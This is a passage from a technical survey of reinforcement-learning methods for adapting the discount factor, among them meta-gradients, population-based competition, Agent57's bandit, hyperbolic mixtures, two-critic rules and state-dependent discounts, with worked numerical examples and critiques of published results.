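where G′ is the target one step later. In tests on eight games, a moderate penalty made learning much faster, and removing it lowered scores significantly. Much of FRODO's success thus depended on steering the learned target back towards the discounted form it was free to abandon.

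Learned Policy Gradient, which Oh and colleagues introduced in the same year, also uses a network to produce the agent's updates. Unlike FRODO, which learns during a single agent's training, it trains that network over many agents and tasks so that the finished rule can train new agents. Liu and colleagues write its outer objective as the expected discounted return, which again requires a discount from outside the learned rule. Google DeepMind's more recent system for discovering update rules also needs one. No matter how much of its inner rule a system learns, its outer loop has to score behavior that earns rewards at different times, and adding up the rewards without discounting amounts to choosing γ′ = 1.

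## Choosing among several discount factors by trial

A designer can also tune γ without derivatives by having the agent try several values and keep those that earn the most reward. This avoids the long chains of derivatives that made meta-gradients noisy, but the agent must try each value long enough for its effect to show, which can take a lot of experience.

### Random changes within one agent

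*Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer and Doya, 2003) describes an early rule of this kind. The rule adds small random changes to γ, the learning rate and a setting that controls how often the agent explores. The agent keeps two running averages of its reward, one recent and one longer-term. If the recent average is higher, the rule moves each setting in the direction of its random change, and if it is lower, in the opposite direction.

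Suppose a random change has raised γ from 0.90 to 0.91. The agent's recent reward has averaged 0.6 per step, against a long-term average of 0.5, so the rule raises the underlying value of γ above 0.90. If the recent average had been only 0.4, the rule would have lowered the underlying value. Neither average is discounted, so γ affects them only by changing how the agent behaves.

The signal is noisy because an agent that is still improving tends to have a higher recent average than long-term average, whatever γ is. The random changes raise γ as often as they lower it, so this effect cancels out, but only over many trials. Each trial also has to be long, because a new γ changes the agent's behavior only after its value estimates have adjusted.

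Schweighofer and Doya tested the rule on a control problem and on a simulated button-pressing task in which each press determined the immediate reward and the next choice. They report that it found suitable settings and readjusted them when the environment changed. The rule has five parameters of its own. Schweighofer and Doya also meant it as a model of animal learning, and suggested that dopamine neurons could carry the signal it needs.

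### Competing agents

Another approach is to train several agents side by side. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, ran 12 agents with slightly different settings. After every 100 episodes, they kept the best agent unchanged and replaced the other 11 with copies of the existing agents, choosing higher scorers more often. Each copy kept its parent's learned network, but each of its settings had a 10% chance of a small random change. For γ near 1, the typical change was 5% of the distance between γ and 1, so a horizon of 100 steps changed by about 5 steps.

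The agents must be compared on a common score because discounted returns computed with different discount factors are not comparable. Suppose one agent earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9 and another earns 0.5 per step with γ = 0.99. The first agent's discounted return is 10 and the second's is 50, although the first earns twice as much per step. Elfwing and colleagues avoided this problem by training each agent on its own discounted return but selecting among agents by total game points.

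They tested the method on two small versions of Tetris and three Atari games, with γ starting near 0.99 in each.

| Game | Final score, fixed settings | Final score, competition | How γ moved | Final γ | Final horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ-Tetris | 263 | 345 | Stable | 0.9908 | 109 |
| 10×10 Tetris | 4,900 | 9,000 | Fell to 0.98, then rose | 0.9886 | 88 |
| Alien | 1,370 | 3,798 | Fell, then rose | 0.9953 | 213 |
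| Amidar | 762 | 1,395 | Fairly stable | 0.9880 | 83 |
| Assault | 2,415 | 4,529 | Rose throughout | 0.9973 | 370 |

In two games, γ fell before it rose, which a schedule that only increases γ could not reproduce. The method also recovered from poor starting values. In SZ-Tetris, an agent with γ fixed at 0.8 and exploration that faded too slowly scored 3 points on average, while the competing agents reached 270 from the same starting settings.

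These gains can't all be due to γ. The competition tuned five settings at once, and the learning rate fell to about a tenth of its starting value or less. Copying successful agents may help even if their settings never change, but Elfwing and colleagues did not test that separately. The 12 agents also used 12 times as much experience as a single agent.

Later the same year, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar method to neural networks more broadly, including machine translation and image generation. The paper emphasizes that the method finds a schedule of settings, whereas an ordinary search looks for one fixed set. But selection on current scores can be short-sighted, like a one-update meta-gradient, and it can remove a higher γ before its benefits appear.

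### Agent57's family of policies

A single agent can hold several discount factors and choose among them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes one such agent, the first to score above the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with its own γ and exploration weight. The exploration weight multiplies a novelty bonus, an extra reward that the agent generates for reaching unfamiliar situations. The least exploratory policy has no bonus and γ = 0.9999, which gives a horizon of 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes of play. The most exploratory policy has an exploration weight of 0.3 and γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. The most exploratory policies have short horizons because novelty bonuses arrive often, while game rewards can be rare.

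The first eight policies give the exploration bonus almost no weight and have γ between 0.997 and 0.9999, so they differ mainly in their horizons. Across the other 24, the discount factor and the bonus weight change together. If the agent favors one of these 24 policies, it is hard to tell which setting helped.

One network estimates future game rewards and another estimates future novelty bonuses. Both take the index of the current policy as an input. The agent collects experience with 256 copies of itself, each of which chooses a policy at the start of an episode and follows it until the episode ends. That experience trains the policy that collected it, so the choice affects both how the agent plays and which policies improve.

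### One bandit choice

Each copy chooses with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly picking among options whose payoffs are unknown. (The name comes from slot machines.) Half the time it picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

average score + 1/√n

where n is the number of times it has used that policy recently. The score is the undiscounted total of game rewards, so all 32 policies compete on equal terms. The second term favors policies that the copy has seldom tried.

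The average covers only a sliding window of recent episodes, because a policy's score changes as the agent learns. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report a window of 160 episodes in their main text but 90 in their table of settings.

Here is an invented example from a game with a top score of 21, showing three of the 32 policies.

| γ of the policy | Recent episodes, n | Average score | 1/√n | Total |
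|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 4 | 14.8 | 0.50 | **15.30** |
| 0.997 | 64 | 15.0 | 0.13 | 15.13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 12.0 | 1.00 | 13.00 |

Although γ = 0.997 has the higher average, the bandit picks γ = 0.9999 because it has tried that value in only four episodes, which is weak evidence. If the next episode scores only 10, the average for γ = 0.9999 falls to 13.84 and its total to 14.29, so γ = 0.997 has the higher total at the next comparison.

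The extra term cannot exceed 1, so with raw scores it matters only in games where scores are small. If every score in the example were a thousand times larger, γ = 0.997 would lead by 200 points and the extra term would be too small to change the choice. Almost all exploration would then come from the half of the choices made at random.

This rule rates a policy by its current score, not by how much the agent learns from it. If a policy scores badly but discovers something useful, the bandit will therefore choose it again mostly by chance.

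To evaluate the agent, the researchers use a separate copy that runs its own bandit over 3,600 episodes to choose a policy. In Skiing this bandit soon settled on a high γ, while in Hero it generally chose a low γ with strong exploration. In four other games, including Beam Rider and Gravitar, it began with short-horizon exploratory policies and moved to longer horizons as training progressed.

### How much the choice of γ adds

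To test the bandit without novelty bonuses, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added it to R2D2, an earlier Atari agent, and had it choose only among discount factors. The proper comparison for this version is an R2D2 agent with a fixed γ and the same learning rule, Retrace.

| Agent | Median score (human = 100%) | Games above human | Mean score, capped at 100% per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R2D2 | 1,936% | 52 | 94.3% |
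| R2D2 with Retrace, fixed γ | 1,458% | 52 | 94.2% |
| R2D2 with Retrace and bandit | 2,358% | 54 | 96.9% |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | 57 | 100% |

The bandit raised the median by 62%. The gain over the original R2D2 was only 22%, because switching to Retrace had lowered the median. R2D2 with the bandit also had a higher median than Agent57. Agent57's advantage was in its worst games, several of which require extensive exploration.

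Skiing shows why a choice of γ is useful. The player must ski downhill through a series of gates, and the only reward comes at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. With γ fixed at 0.9999, R2D2 averaged −4,596 in Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' table, slightly below the human score of −4,337, although they write that this setting beats the human. Using this γ in every game made training very unstable. With the bandit choosing γ, R2D2 averaged −3,851 on Skiing and still did well in other games.

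Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on Skiing, 390 times the 200 million usually used for Atari. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports Agent57's scores after 1 billion frames, when it was still below the benchmark in nine of the first twelve games alphabetically. A later agent, MEME, beat the benchmark in all twelve within 200 million frames.

### Mixing several horizons

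An agent that learns values at several discount factors can also act on a mixture of those values. Suppose an agent averages two value estimates, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9. Delaying an immediate reward by one step multiplies its weight by 0.7, but delaying a reward from 10 steps to 11 multiplies its weight by about 0.9, because by then the estimate with γ = 0.5 contributes almost nothing. A single γ cannot produce this pattern, because it reduces the weight by the same factor at every step.

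*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) used such mixtures to imitate hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Psychologists have found this pattern in people and animals. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365 days.

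Ordinary bootstrapping cannot learn hyperbolic values directly, because it needs the same γ at every step, and in hyperbolic discounting that factor changes with the delay. The solution uses the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, averaging γ^t over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for delays of one, two and three steps. The agent therefore learns a limited number of ordinary value functions and adds them with fixed weights, so the mixture doesn't adapt during training.

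This kind of discounting suits an environment where the danger is unknown. A single γ corresponds to a known, constant danger. If the danger instead varies between episodes and follows an exponential distribution, the average chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

Fedus and colleagues tested a mixture of discount factors in Pathworld, where the agent picks one of several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, and each episode has its own hidden risk of death per step. With k = 0.05, the tenth path is worth 1.67 on average, but an agent with γ = 0.975 would value it at 0.80. The mixture's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single γ tested. However, an agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the correct path, so the mixture's better estimates did not lead to a better choice. The mixture was also only slightly more accurate when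 the true risk followed a uniform distribution, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

On Atari, Fedus and colleagues added the mixture to a version of Rainbow and improved its score in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. They then trained an agent that learned the same set of value functions but acted on only one. Its performance was not significantly different from the first agent's.

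The benefit therefore came from learning several horizons, whether or not the agent used them to choose actions. The value functions share most of their network, so the extra predictions act as an auxiliary task that improves the shared layers. The extra training did not help every version of the agent. Rainbow replays experiences with large TD errors more often, and the multi-horizon version averaged those errors over all its discount factors. This form of replay lowered its scores in four of ten games. Using only the error for the largest γ looked better in preliminary runs.

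These results also complicate the R2D2 comparison. The version with the bandit learned several horizons, while the fixed-γ version learned one, so some of the gain may have come from learning the extra horizons as an auxiliary task. A cleaner test would give both versions the same discount factors and have one choose among them with the bandit and the other at random. Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, chose its policies at random. Adding a bandit to an improved version of Never Give Up helped less than adding one to R2D2, and the bandit added to Never Give Up also controlled exploration.

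### A gate that depends on the state

Samiei and colleagues let the mixture change with the agent's situation. They cite evidence, including *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* by Masset and others (2025), that different dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales. They take this as a reason to build agents that learn at several timescales and shift between them.

They first measured how the best γ depends on the layout of rewards, using the item-collecting task with the 40 items grouped in two clusters at opposite ends of the grid. When the items were tightly clustered, the best of ten discount factors was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps. When they were more widely scattered, it was 0.969, or 32 steps. Longer horizons also worked better when each cluster had fewer items. Each horizon tested was about twice the one before it, so 16 and 32 were adjacent values, and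 the true optimum may have shifted by much less.

The adaptive agent has ten critics, each with a fixed γ. A small network called a gate takes the state as input and assigns the critics weights that add up to 1. The agent acts on the weighted average of the critics' action values. The gate learns from the TD error of this average, calculated with γ = 1.

Suppose two critics with equal weights estimate an action's value at 4 and 10, for an average of 7. The agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a mixed value of 8, so the undiscounted target is 9. The average is below the target, so the gate shifts weight to the critic that estimated 10. If the next state's value were 4, the target would be 5, and the gate would shift weight to the critic that estimated 4.

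Samiei and colleagues argue that the gate should find the best horizon if the critic with that horizon has the smallest undiscounted error. But a critic with γ = 1 that has learned its values exactly has no undiscounted error, so the gate would favor it in every task, including those where γ = 1 performs badly. When the gate favors a shorter horizon, it is probably because the long-horizon critics are still inaccurate.

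In the main experiment, the agent spent 4,000 episodes on each of the three grid tasks in turn: the scattered items, the distant goal and the four rooms with a jackpot. The researchers repeated the sequence with ten random seeds. Returns stayed between 36 and 40 points, comparable to those from the best fixed discount factors.

The gate's choices were less consistent. In the first task, it put most of its weight on the five discount factors that had worked best individually. In the second, it favored effective values in eight of the ten runs, but seven of the ten available values were effective, so a random choice would have done almost as well. In the third, only three values worked well, and the gate settled on one of them in four runs and favored worse values in five others.

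The agent still collected the 36-point jackpot in every run, but it collected the remaining 4 points less reliably. In some runs it succeeded while favoring a γ with which an ordinary agent had failed. Samiei and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture does more than select a good horizon. The agent may also have benefited from what it had learned in the first two tasks, which contain the same elements as the third.

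The agent did not have to detect task changes itself. At each switch, the researchers reset its exploration and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task. They did not compare the gate with other adaptive methods. Their critics stored values in tables, so the experiment does not show whether the approach would work with neural networks.

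## Setting the discount factor from confidence and reward variance

Some methods set γ from quantities the agent already computes while learning, such as its prediction errors or the disagreement between two critics, instead of trying out several values. They do this so that the agent looks less far ahead where it knows little about the future.

### Ignorance and randomness

An agent can be unsure of a state's return for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little experience of the state, and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the rewards that follow, which makes the return vary between visits however well the agent knows the state.

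*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a way to measure ignorance and randomness separately. Several critics each predict the whole distribution of possible returns. Disagreement between the critics measures ignorance, and the variance of their averaged prediction measures randomness.

Suppose two critics' predictions of the return average 10 in each of two states. In state A, both critics predict a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability. They agree exactly, so the measured ignorance is zero, but the variance of the return is 100. In state B, one critic predicts exactly 5 and the other exactly 15. The variance between the critics is 25, but their averaged prediction has no spread. More visits would resolve the disagreement about B but would not reduce the variance of the return in A.

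Randomness makes long horizons harder to learn because the noise in each reward adds up. If every reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Detecting that an action immediately earns one extra point therefore takes nearly ten times as many samples at the higher γ. With enough samples the noise averages out at either value, so randomness does harm mainly by keeping the agent's estimates uncertain for longer. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) describe this problem in agents that plan from a fixed data set. When random outside events affect the environment, long-horizon planners tend to overfit the events in the data.

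A TD error reflects both kinds of uncertainty. While the critic is poor, its mistakes contribute much of the error, but once it is accurate, only randomness remains. *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods* uses this fact to estimate the variance of the return with a second learner, whose reward is the squared TD error and whose discount factor is γ². Because randomness still produces TD errors, a rule that lowers γ wherever they are large would keep it low in noisy states even after the agent had learned their values perfectly.

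### Two critics with different discount factors

MyeongSeop Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discount Factor for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks with Uncertainty*, start with two discount factors far apart and move them towards each other. The lower one, γ₁, starts at 0.5 and trains the policy. The upper one, γ₂, starts at 0.99 and serves as a comparison. Each has its own critic. In every round of training, the agent takes four steps:

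1. It collects a batch of experience, or draws one from its replay memory.
2. It computes the average advantage over the batch twice, once with each discount factor and the matching critic.
3. If the average is lower under γ₁, it raises γ₁ by c/σ. If the average is lower under γ₂, it cuts γ₂ by c/σ.
4. It updates the policy using γ₁.

When the two discount factors meet, the adjustment stops for good and the agent keeps that value for the rest of training. The constant c is a step size, and σ is a correction based on the squared TD error D:

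σ = 1 + |D_previous − D| / D

If D is steady, σ is 1 and the discount factor moves by a full step. If D falls from 4 to 2, σ is 2 and the discount factor moves by half a step. The correction slows the search while the critic's errors are changing quickly, but never changes its direction. It also has the same effect whether the critic is still learning or the rewards are random, since both make D fluctuate.

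Kim and colleagues treat the average advantage as a measure of confidence in the return. If the agent collects more reward than the critic predicted, they consider future rewards dependable and a higher γ safe. If it collects less, they conclude that the critic is overestimating and that γ should be lower. They picture the average advantage as a curve over γ that peaks somewhere between 0.5 and 0.99. As long as the curve has a single peak and does not move, repeatedly shifting the worse endpoint inward leads to that peak. However, the lower endpoint γ₁ can never fall and the upper endpoint γ₂ can never rise, so the agent cannot undo an early mistake.

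### Where the two discount factors met

Kim and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Tetris and with SAC on a simulated robot arm. In Tetris, each action places one piece. The agent earns 1, 3, 6 or 10 points for clearing one to four lines at once and loses a point when the game ends. The robot arm must reach a goal without colliding. Its movements are noisy, and it receives 1, 2 or 3 points at random for reaching the goal. In one version the episode ends at the goal, while in the other a new goal appears each time the arm reaches one, and the episode continues until the arm collides.

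The rule settled at γ = 0.72 in Tetris (a horizon of about 4 steps), close to 0.98 in one-goal planning (about 50 steps) and 0.76 in continuing planning (about 4 steps).

| Discount factor | Tetris, average lines cleared | One goal, success rate | Continuing goals, average paths completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-critic rule | 139.3 | 88.5% | 287.8 |
| Rising schedule | 29.9 | 89.2% | 194.7 |
| Fixed, 0.99 (0.98 for one goal) | 26.0 | 88.8% | 155.8 |
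| Fixed, 0.9 | 65.0 | – | 212.9 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | – | 82.2% | – |
| Fixed, 0.75 | – | – | 231.9 |
| Fixed, 0.7 | 97.9 | 78.3% | – |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 35.9 | 65.9% | 189.1 |

In all three tasks, the rule ended near the best of the fixed values tested. It beat the schedule by a wide margin in Tetris and continuing planning. The schedule, which François-Lavet and colleagues had used for DQN, kept raising γ towards 0.99. That was the worst fixed value in both tasks, so any schedule ending there was at a disadvantage. In one-goal planning, where a high γ worked well, the schedule did slightly better than the rule.

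The size of the gains is harder to explain. In Tetris, the adaptive agent finished with almost the same γ as the agent with γ fixed at 0.7 but cleared 42% more lines. In continuing planning, it completed 24% more paths than the agent with γ fixed at 0.75. The changing γ may have helped during training, or the best γ may lie between the values tested. The gains may also be due to random variation between runs, and Kim and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the variation in scores or the step size.

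The Tetris agents were also weak compared with Petrik and Scherrer's much earlier ones, which cleared thousands of lines per game with similarly short horizons.

The results also only weakly support the idea that random rewards call for a short horizon. Kim and colleagues added movement noise and random payoffs to the robot task, yet a γ of 0.98 still worked well when the episode ended at the first goal. The low γ helped only when new goals kept appearing, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting collisions on the way to goals the agent has not yet seen.

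### What the average advantage measures

*The argument in this part is the author's own, not Kim and colleagues'.* *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* gives the standard definition of the advantage: the value of an action minus the value of its state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with both values computed at the same γ. If the agent chooses its actions with its current policy and the critic is exact, then

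average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions = V(s)

average of A(s, a) over the policy's actions = V(s) − V(s) = 0

This is true in every state and at every γ, so the curve the rule is meant to climb would be flat. With an exact critic, any difference between γ₁ and γ₂ in a batch would come only from sampling noise. In practice the critics are not exact, and the signal comes largely from their errors. If a critic underestimates the value of every state by the same amount u, the average one-step advantage is (1 − γ)u. If it overestimates by u, the average is −(1 − γ)u.

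A simple example shows how this can distort the rule's adjustments. An agent has only one action, so no discount factor is better than another. The action always earns a reward of 1. Both critics start at zero and learn by simple TD updates with a learning rate of 0.1. After 100 updates, the critic with γ = 0.5 has almost reached its correct value of 2, and its average advantage is 0.006. The critic with γ = 0.99 is still far below its correct value of 100, and its average advantage is 0.90. The rule would raise γ₁ because the critic with the higher discount factor learns more slowly. If the reward were −1 instead, both advantages would change sign and the rule would lower γ₂.

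Something similar may have happened in Tetris. Kim and colleagues report that γ₁ stayed at 0.5 while γ₂ fell from 0.99 to 0.72, and that γ₁ then rose to match it. An untrained player clears few lines and keeps losing, so its early rewards are mostly negative, which would push γ₂ down until play improved. If so, the final γ would depend on how far γ₂ had fallen by then, and therefore on the step size. This explanation fits one-goal planning less well, because an untrained robot arm presumably also collides often, yet γ settled near 0.98.

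With SAC, the average advantage can be nonzero even for an exact critic, because the actions in the replay memory come from older policies. If the current policy is better than those, the stored actions look worse than average and the advantage is negative. This measures how much the policy has changed rather than which γ is better.

The rule is easier to defend as a check on overestimation. If a far-sighted critic keeps predicting more than the agent receives, that is a good reason to shorten the horizon, and DQN failed in this way when γ rose above 0.99. But neither average measures how well an agent trained with γ₂ would play, because only γ₁ is used to train the policy that collects the data. Kim and colleagues write that their γ "converges to the optimal constant discount factor". It settled near good values in their three tasks, but the argument from average advantage does not explain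 why it should do so elsewhere. A useful test would be to start the critics' estimates too high in some runs and too low in others. The best γ for the task would stay the same, so a large difference in the γ the rule settled on would count against the claim.

### Observed values and policy feedback

*State-Wise Adaptive Discounting from Experience (SADE)* (Zinzuvadiya and Behzadan, 2021) gives each state its own discount rate. As the agent completes episodes, it adjusts these rates based on the state values it observes. The method is inspired by research showing that people's willingness to wait for a reward depends partly on past experience.

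Zinzuvadiya and Behzadan report that agents using Q-learning, a basic method for learning action values, needed significantly less experience and converged faster with an adaptive discount factor than with a fixed one. Faster convergence alone is weak evidence, because a lower γ makes value estimates settle sooner whether or not the resulting policy is good. The reduction in experience is stronger evidence if both agents had to reach the same undiscounted score. Zinzuvadiya's master's thesis, *Adaptive Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also develops a version for DQN that adjusts the discount factor by batch, and tests it on an Atari game.

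*Proximal Policy Optimization With Policy Feedback* (Gu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) changes how PPO trains its critic. An ordinary critic learns from the actions the agent took. The paper's critic also uses the policy's action probabilities, an idea borrowed from expected Sarsa. Suppose the policy chooses an action worth 10 with probability 0.8 and one worth 0 with probability 0.2. A target based on one sampled action contains either 10 or 0, while a target based on the probabilities always contains 8. Using the probabilities removes the randomness of the agent's choices, but not that of the environment.

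The method also includes a discount factor clipped to stay within set limits, which Gu and colleagues designed to make the critic respond more to policy changes and to improve its accuracy early in training. On Atari games and control tasks, the complete method learned faster than PPO, earned more reward and varied less. That comparison does not separate the effect of the discount factor from those of the new critic target and loss functions.

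### Disagreement between two critics

A more direct way to respond to ignorance is to shorten the horizon where critics disagree. Wang and colleagues built such a rule as a comparison for AdaGamma, their own method. For each state, they compute

γ(s) = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−x)

where x is the absolute difference between two critics' estimates, multiplied by a scale factor that is partly learned. SAC already trains two critics, so the rule costs almost nothing there. PPO has only one, so they add a second, which they use solely to measure disagreement.

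With limits of 0.9 and 0.999, the rule gives these horizons:

| Scaled disagreement, x | γ(s) | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | about 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | about 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | about 25 |
| 2 | 0.913 | about 12 |

The horizon shrinks most while the critics still nearly agree. A scaled disagreement of 0.1 shortens it by nine tenths, while increasing the disagreement from 0.5 to 2 removes only another 13 steps.

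The gap between two critics' estimates is also a rough measure of uncertainty. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, the gap would be less than a tenth of a critic's typical error about 6% of the time by chance. In practice, their errors are correlated because both learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong value. The gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. A difference of 5 is trivial for a state worth 1,000 and large for a state worth 10, but the rule shortens both horizons equally.

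Wang and colleagues say this rule follows the intuition of Kim and colleagues, whose method they describe as measuring disagreement within an ensemble. But the method in Kim and colleagues' paper compares average advantages, and its two critics differ by design because they use different discount factors. The scores below therefore don't test Kim and colleagues' method. They are averages over five seeds, and the last column gives the highest score among all the fixed discount factors that Wang and colleagues tried.

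| Agent and task | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Disagreement rule | Best fixed γ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, safe navigation | 27.8 | 27.5 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) |
| SAC, humanoid robot | 5,371 | 6,606 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) |
| SAC, four-legged robot | 3,101 | 3,621 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) |
| PPO, safe navigation | 22.6 | 22.6 | 25.7 (γ = 0.999) |
| PPO, humanoid robot | 412 | 434 | 456 (γ = 0.995) |
| PPO, four-legged robot | 990 | 1,019 | 1,065 (γ = 0.998) |

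The rule raised SAC's score by 23% on the humanoid and 17% on the four-legged robot compared with the usual γ of 0.99. It beat the best fixed value (last column) only on the humanoid, by 4%. That comparison favors the fixed value, because finding it required trying all the candidates. Even so, much of the rule's benefit on the two robots seems to come from using a lower γ overall, which doesn't require measuring disagreement.

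In the navigation task, where the agent must also avoid hazards, SAC's average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 37.5. The standard deviations were 41 and 33, so the difference could be due to chance. With DDPG, another actor-critic algorithm, the rule raised the humanoid score from 166 to 454 but lowered the four-legged robot's from 3,137 to 2,916.

Another doubt is that the average discount factors may reflect the rule's settings more than the critics' confidence. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.9495 for SAC in the navigation task, exactly halfway between 0.9 and 0.999. They report 0.9745 for both the humanoid and the four-legged robot, although the bodies and tasks are very different. Such neat agreement would be surprising if the rule were responding to each agent's uncertainty.

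### Unfamiliar states and noisy states

A short horizon in unfamiliar states can discourage exploration where the agent needs it most. Many exploration methods instead use uncertainty to encourage exploration. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) describes a common approach that adds a bonus to the value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them, and usually measures uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of networks.

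Suppose an agent has once found a reward of 10 at the end of a corridor 20 steps long. At γ = 0.999, the reward is worth 9.8 at the entrance. If the critics disagree about every state in the corridor, so that γ(s) is 0.913 throughout, the reward is worth only 1.6. The agent then prefers a familiar reward of 2 nearby and stops entering the corridor. It collects no new data there, so the critics may continue to disagree.

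Penalties have the reverse effect. A rule meant to make the agent cautious can make it underestimate unfamiliar dangers. If the corridor ended in a penalty of 10, the agent would count it as 1.6 and might enter too readily.

One reply is that the horizon need not control exploration. SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, and a designer can add a separate bonus for novelty, as in Agent57, where the most exploratory policies had the shortest horizons. The objection also doesn't apply to offline agents, which cannot explore, and Hu and colleagues found that a lower γ can make such agents usefully pessimistic. The tests by Wang and colleagues don't settle whether the objection holds for online agents, because both robots receive rewards at almost every step and have little need to search for distant ones.

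Lowering γ in noisy states can also change which policy is best. Kim and colleagues give a simple example of a continuing task in which one policy earns 1 point every two steps and another earns 2 points every three steps. The second earns a third more in the long run, but the first has the higher discounted value when γ is below about 0.62. Adding zero-mean noise to these rewards would not change the long-run totals, but a rule that responded to the noise by lowering γ to 0.6 would make the agent prefer the worse policy.

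When each state has its own γ, even a small cut in it can have this effect. Suppose two routes each take three steps. The left one ends in a reward of 10 and the right one in a reward of 12. At γ = 0.99, the right route is worth 11.6 and the left 9.7. Now suppose the right route passes through two states with random rewards that average zero, and the rule lowers γ to 0.9 in both. The right route's value falls to 9.6, so the agent goes left and earns 2 points less on average each time.

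Lowering γ(s) in noisy states is an unreliable way to avoid risk, even if a designer is willing to accept that loss. A low γ(s) shrinks the value of everything that comes after the state, but doesn't penalize the random reward itself. The penalty for passing through a noisy state therefore depends on the later rewards, and if those are negative overall, the noise makes the route look better.

The better defense is that the distortion can be temporary. When γ depends on disagreement among the critics, it should return to its upper limit as data accumulates and they come to agree. When γ depends on randomness in the rewards, the noise and the distortion both persist, even after a critic is well trained and no longer needs a lower γ. The meta-gradient experiment on the chain of signal and noise states also produced low discount factors in the noisy states, but its outer loop could raise them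 again if a longer horizon improved its predictions, which a fixed formula based on reward variance cannot do.

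## Learning a separate discount factor for each state

When γ depends on the state, the weight of a delayed reward is the product of the discounts on the way to it:

G = r₀ + γ(s₀)r₁ + γ(s₀)γ(s₁)r₂ + γ(s₀)γ(s₁)γ(s₂)r₃ + …

Suppose an agent passes through five states without reward and receives 10 in the sixth. The third state has a γ of 0.5 and the others 0.99.

| State | γ(s) | Value if γ were 0.99 everywhere | Value with these discounts |
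|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.51 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 9.61 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9.70 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 9.90 | 9.90 |

When each state has its own discount factor, the formula 1/(1 − γ) no longer gives a state's horizon, because the horizon also depends on the discount factors of the states ahead. Passing through state 3 discounts later rewards as much as about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. State 1 therefore loses half its value, although the formula gives it a horizon of 100 steps.

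The loss compounds if the agent keeps returning to these five states. If it loops through them and earns 1 per step, state 1 is worth 7.6, compared with 100 with a constant discount factor of 0.99. Another loop that avoids state 3 but earns only 0.5 per step is worth 50, so the agent would choose it despite the lower reward.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows that changing a constant γ cannot reverse the ranking of policies if each policy is scored by its average value over the states it visits in the long run. This score equals the policy's average reward times 1/(1 − γ), and that factor is the same for every policy. A state-dependent γ can change the ranking, so it can change the objective even by this measure.

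### Discounts that end an episode

Yoshida, Uchibe and Doya (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with state-dependent discount factor*, applied state-dependent discounting to Q-learning. According to the *ncu FY2012 Annual Report 14* from OIST, the Japanese institute where they did the work, they used simulated evolution to search for a good discount function and compared it with a constant γ. Yeh (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Learning with State-Action-Dependent Discounting*, reports that the state-dependent version did better in Yoshida et al.'s simulation and that they also proved convergence.

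The simplest proofs require every discount to be below 1, so that exact backups shrink errors as they do with a constant γ. *Transition Based Discount Factor for Model Free Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this argument for discounts that depend on the state, the action and the next state.

White allows some discounts to equal 1, as long as the policy keeps reaching at least one transition with a lower discount. A discount of 0 on a transition ends an episode, since later rewards don't count. The same learning rule can therefore handle tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

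White illustrates the choice of discount with a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a 5-by-5 grid. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, and turns add a further penalty, which is larger when the passenger is on board. The discount is 0.99 except at the pickup.

- With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup action, the taxi approaches the passenger from a direction that saves turns later. The trip costs 7.7.
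- With 0 on the pickup action, the taxi ignores everything after the pickup and arrives facing the wrong way. The trip costs 8.
- With 0 attached to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never delivers the passenger. It leaves the pickup point and drives back again, forever.

The taxi in the last case keeps returning because each arrival stops all later penalties from counting, which makes going back look better than driving to the destination. A learned γ(s) that is very low in one state could trap an agent in the same way.

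### Discounts above 1

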